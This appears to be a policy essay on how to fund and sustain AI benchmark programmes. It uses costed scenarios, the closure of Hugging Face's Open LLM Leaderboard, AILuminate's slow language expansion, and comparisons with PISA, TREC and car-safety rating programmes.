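Skipping a year harms an AI benchmark more than a school test, because AI systems change much faster. When the OECD postponed the 2021 round of PISA to 2022 because of the pandemic, it missed one group of 15-year-olds, but the next group could take the same test. If an AI benchmark skips 2027, a model that is released that spring and withdrawn before the 2028 round never gets a score. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 60% in six months, so readers with only the 2026 and 2028 results wouldn't know when an improvement happened.

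The carried-over tasks also become less useful during the gap. By 2028 the best models may solve nearly all of them, and the models tested on them in 2026 may no longer be available to test on the new tasks. Staff who know how the programme handled doubtful answers may also have left.

A programme short of money can avoid most of this damage by running a reduced round. Running 20 models once on 100 carried-over tasks in one language takes 2,000 runs, which cost $4,000 at $2 each or $60,000 at $30. Such a round would be too small to distinguish models with similar scores and would not cover other languages, but it would continue the yearly series. A reserve that covers the permanent staff and one reduced round is a sensible minimum.

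### Why Hugging Face closed its leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the best-known public rankings, closed despite its popularity. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts downloadable AI models, started it in 2023. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes it as one of the first leaderboards to test any submitted model under exactly the same conditions. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that more than two million people visited it in ten months and about 300,000 used it each month.

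By then the tests had become too easy. Hugging Face replaced them in June 2024 with six harder ones, but the new version lasted only about nine months. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) dates the closure to 13 March 2025, when the new version held results for 4,576 models. Kearns reports that the creators considered it obsolete because the six tests didn't measure new reasoning abilities or the work of AI agents. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists the project as archived, with more than 11,000 models tested in total.

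Retiring the tests was reasonable. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists saturation, high error rates, obsolete tasks and outdated assumptions as grounds for retiring a benchmark, and at least two of them applied here. Hugging Face could have replaced the tests again and kept the leaderboard, but agent tests would have cost more. Runs in the study by Kapoor and colleagues cost $1.84 on average, so testing each of the 4,576 models once on 50 agent tasks would cost about $420,000. This is a rough estimate, because small models would probably cost less to run than the leading ones in that study. There is no evidence that Hugging Face closed the leaderboard to save money.

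The ranking's users had no obvious way to pay for a replacement. Less than $10 a year from each of the 300,000 monthly users would have covered the cheapest version of the worked budget, but the ranking was free, and most users would have had little reason to contribute.

In a post on Hugging Face's site, burtenshaw welcomed the alternative, a collection of leaderboards maintained by different groups, because it was more sustainable than relying on one company. Fourrier (2025) counts 200 such community-led benchmarks in *Panorama of LM evaluations*. One user replied angrily that independent developers could not compare their own models on the remaining rankings, and suggested a paid leaderboard for large models because they cost so much to test. The first alternative in the post was Chatbot Arena, which soon became the investor-backed company Arena.

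Many small projects can share the work, but someone has to keep each of them current. Akhtar and colleagues note that many leaderboards lack regular updates and may leave out new models. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Only one regularly updated his. He assumed that developers would soon train on any question he published, so he gave each dataset an expiry date. The other four had no plans to update theirs, mainly because the work was expensive or brought little reward.

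One of the four had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it. A sample of five people, found mostly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common this is. But the explanation is plausible, and a programme can cheaply address the problem by asking ministries, companies and journalists each year which decisions they based on its scores. The answers would also help it raise money.

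### What each kind of growth costs

A programme can add countries, languages or subjects, and each affects a different cost. The estimates below use the prices in the worked budget, with 20 models and five runs per task. The lower figures assume that a run costs $2 and an item takes one day to produce. The higher figures assume that a run costs $30 and, for the new subject only, that an item takes three weeks.

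| Addition | Extra cost in the first year | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A country whose language the benchmark already covers | Mainly staff time and meetings | Its government |
| All 500 tasks in a new language | $140,000 to $1.54 million | Governments and companies that serve its speakers |
| 50 locally written tasks in a new language | $90,000 to $230,000 | The same, or a development donor |
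| 100 tasks in a new subject, in one language | $180,000 to $1.56 million | Ministries, professional bodies and large buyers in that field |

If Austria joins a programme that already tests in German, it brings in money and adds almost no testing cost. A programme that wants a stronger budget should therefore start with countries that share a language with existing members. The finance ministries of those new countries may be hard to persuade, though, because they can already get the scores in their language for free.

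Adding a language costs more in the first year because the programme has to translate all 500 tasks, at $80 each, for a total of $40,000. After that, it translates only the replacement tasks. The runs cost between $100,000 and $1.5 million every year. More languages make the results useful to more people, but they don't make the benchmark last longer. EvalEval Coalition (2026) found that covering several languages had no significant effect on saturation.

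Writing 50 local tasks is cheaper than running the whole test in another language, and it can reveal problems that translated questions miss, such as a model's errors about local law. But a set of 50 is better for finding serious weaknesses than for deciding which of two good models is slightly stronger, because a model with a true score of 70% could easily score six or seven points higher or lower depending on which tasks the writers chose.

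Writing the tasks accounts for most of the cost of a new subject if each one takes an expert weeks. Running them can cost more than writing them if the programme adds the subject in every language at once, since 100 tasks in ten languages require 100,000 runs, which cost up to $3 million. Starting in one language limits the loss if the tasks turn out to be poor.

Some subjects already have a yearly supply of new questions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that evaluators also use to test AI models, has new problems every year because the students need them. A medical or legal examination board might let the programme use unpublished questions before an exam. The board would have a reason to help, because it would learn how well AI systems do on its exam, but it would risk exposing its questions to a developer. For closed models, it would be safer to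 run the test just after the exam, before the questions spread online.

### How school tests added countries

PISA began with 32 countries in 2000 and reached 81 countries and economies in 2022. It could grow because each new participant covered its own costs to get scores for its own pupils, an incentive that AI benchmarks mostly lack.

Many poorer countries needed a different test as well as financial help. Large numbers of their pupils could answer so few questions on the main PISA test that the results gave little information about what they knew. The donor-supported PISA for Development added easier questions and reported scores on the main PISA scale. Seven countries used it to test pupils in schools. Three of them, Cambodia, Guatemala and Paraguay, took part in the main round in 2022, but Ecuador, Honduras, Senegal and Zambia did not. The pandemic may have influenced those decisions.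 Even so, a donor that pays for a country's first round can't count on the government to pay for the next.

Montoya and Crouch report in *An entitlement to learning assessment support* that Spain provided the initial funding for LLECE, a UNESCO programme that compares schoolchildren's learning across Latin America. Participating countries later included it in their national budgets, and their evaluation institutes took over the coordination. The institutes probably helped sustain the funding, because an agency with permanent staff can request it again each year.

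LLECE's countries have kept the programme going for decades, but its main studies, held in 1997, 2006, 2013 and 2019, were six to nine years apart. A yearly AI benchmark would need money from its countries far more often, and they would all have to agree without taking several years.

Other regional tests have had more trouble. Montoya and Crouch name PASEC in French-speaking Africa and PILNA in the Pacific, which donors fund, and SEACMEQ, which countries in eastern and southern Africa manage themselves. All three struggle to secure lasting funding and a permanent place in national systems. Hardly any country has permanently committed to the basic reading and arithmetic tests that donors and citizens' groups support. The United States helped fund two of those tests, and it closed its main aid agency in 2025.

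Montoya and Crouch argue that poorer countries often choose whichever test a donor will pay for. They propose a fund that pays the full cost for low-income countries and lets each country choose its own test using an independent guide. Countries would pay a larger share as they become richer and gain experience. Montoya directs the UNESCO statistics institute that would publish the guide, so the plan would give her institute more influence. But separating who pays for a test from who chooses it would be just as valuable in AI, where a donor might otherwise fund tests only in the languages in which it runs projects.

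The country's rising share would also limit what donors spend. Suppose a country's 50 local tasks cost $90,000 a year. If donors pay everything in the first year and reduce their share by 25 percentage points each year, they spend $225,000 in total and the country pays the full cost from the fifth year. Montoya and Crouch would tie the share to a country's wealth and capacity instead of the calendar, which is fairer but makes it harder to know when the subsidy will end.

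### How TREC and car testing spread

TREC grew mainly by inspiring programmes elsewhere. It had included searches across several languages since the 1990s, and in 2000 European researchers took over its work on European languages and ran it as a separate programme, CLEF. European Union research projects funded CLEF for years, and its organisers set up an association in 2013 to keep it going after that funding ended. In Japan, a national research institute has run NTCIR since the late 1990s, with an emphasis on Asian languages. FIRE began in India in 2008 with government support, and its first languages included Bengali, Hindi and Marathi.

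All these programmes follow TREC's basic method, but NIST didn't have to pay for testing in Bengali, and a cut in the American budget wouldn't have closed FIRE. However, each programme has its own documents and questions, so results from FIRE and CLEF aren't directly comparable. Researchers can still learn from both, but a ministry that wants to compare one model's Hindi with its French needs a common scale.

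Car testing spread in a similar way. The United States was crash-testing new cars for consumers by the late 1970s, and Australia and Japan had their own programmes before Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997. Programmes for Latin America and Southeast Asia followed around 2010. The programmes have different funders, and the same number of stars can mean different things because the rules vary by region and year.

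In 2014 Global NCAP, a British charity that supports car safety rating programmes, tested five popular small cars sold in India. All five received zero stars for protecting adults. The Indian government launched its own rating programme, Bharat NCAP, in 2023. The charity's tests contributed to this, as did other pressures, including new safety laws. The tests also let the government see what a rating could reveal before it had to pay for one. Nine years passed between the first tests and the national programme, much longer than most grants last.

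Australia and New Zealand share a programme, ANCAP, which adopted Euro NCAP's test rules in 2018 and can base ratings on crash tests carried out in Europe if the local car is similar enough. ANCAP then avoids paying to destroy another car, and both regions get comparable results. AI programmes could share test runs even more easily, because the same model is often on sale in many countries.

### AILuminate's slow expansion into new languages

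At AILuminate's launch in December 2024, MLCommons promised French, Chinese and Hindi versions in early 2025. French was ready by February, when MLCommons postponed Chinese and Hindi until later that year. In May, MLCommons (2025) announced a first trial in Chinese and a partnership with NASSCOM, India's technology trade association, to develop tests in Hindi. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* now lists English, French and limited Chinese as existing languages. Hindi is still under research, along with Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

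The method probably explains part of the delay. For the new research, partners are preparing more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, writing them for each local culture and having native speakers check them. They are also adapting AILuminate's 12 categories of harm to each region, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* likewise lists subjective translations and grading among the limitations of the government institutes' joint test in ten languages.

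Adapting a test to each country makes it more relevant but makes the results harder to compare. If the Korean and Hindi versions define a dangerous answer differently, a better grade in Korean may reflect the definition instead of the model. To address this, the programme can run a common set of tasks in every language and report the local tasks separately.

The partners have a reason to pay for the work. They include Google and Microsoft, universities in India, South Korea and Japan, and public bodies in Singapore and South Korea. Staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind lead the work. Both companies have customers in these countries and will benefit from better safety tests, but they also build AI models, so someone else should have the final say over the secret tasks and scoring. The current research focuses on the Asia-Pacific region, and none of the languages it names is African. Smaller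 markets will probably need public money or donations.

### One central programme or several linked ones

A single central programme is cheaper than several regional centres. If each centre spent $1.2 million a year on staff and security, four would cost $3.6 million a year more than one, which is more than the total in the cheapest version of the worked budget. The four centres would also waste money running the same models on similar English tasks, and would have four sets of secret questions to protect.

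Regional centres are better at writing local tasks, and their funders can't all leave at once. A government that distrusts an American or European centre may also trust results from one in its own region, though the government could then favour that centre's local developers.

A mixed arrangement would keep most of these benefits. One centre would choose a common set of tasks, run them on every model and publish the main ranking. Regional institutes would write and pay for local tasks, and the centre would run those on the same models with the same software. Each region would publish its own results on an agreed date. If a region ran out of money, its local scores would stop but the main ranking would continue. If the centre failed, the regions would still have their tasks and staff, but they would lose the common scale unless another institute held a secure copy of the common tasks.

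The centre still has to guard against members that add more in costs than they pay. Suppose ten new countries pay $50,000 each and all expect the full test in their own language. At $2 a run, each language costs $140,000 in its first year, so the programme loses $900,000. At $30 a run, it loses almost $15 million.

Membership should not include an automatic right to a new language. A country could join for a modest fee and receive the full test in its language once it or a sponsor had covered the cost of adding it. Countries that can't pay could contribute task writers and reviewers, which would save the programme money and improve its local tasks. If all members vote on the budget, any proposal to add a language should have to name who will pay for it. Otherwise a majority of small contributors could vote for expansion that a few large ones would have to fund.

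### From a pilot to permanent funding

**A pilot on grants.** Donors would pay for four annual rounds of the cheapest version of the programme. At $2.8 million a year, that is about $11 million before price rises. A two-year grant would probably be too short, because governments often plan their budgets more than a year ahead and may not consider joining until they have seen a result.

The programme would be ready for the next stage if it had published two rounds on the announced dates, with enough shared tasks to compare them fairly, and an outside team had confirmed a sample of the scores. At least five governments should also have committed money for the runs, not only sent letters of support. If fewer than five have done so after the third round, the donors can use the fourth to archive the results, release the old tasks and look for another organisation to take over.

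The programme needs a core of at least five paying countries if no funder may supply more than 20% of its income. For an $8 million programme, five equal members would pay $1.6 million each. They should sign three-year pledges that end at different times, and build a reserve before adding languages. Donors could still help poorer countries, but their money should no longer pay for the basic ranking.

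At this stage, the programme should have renewed at least one large pledge after publishing a result that the funder disliked, and its accounts should show that it could complete the next round without its largest contributor. Good attendance at meetings is not a sufficient test. New countries can join before the programme meets these conditions if they pay the costs they add.

A contribution formula makes sense once there are too many members to negotiate each payment separately. A levy on developers is reasonable if a legislature guarantees the benchmark a fixed sum and bars the companies from any involvement in its tasks. Before either begins, the members should agree on a budget for three rounds and on what happens when someone doesn't pay.

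The first payments could still arrive late, or a developer could challenge the levy in court. The countries should therefore keep their earlier pledges in force until the new system has paid for one complete round.
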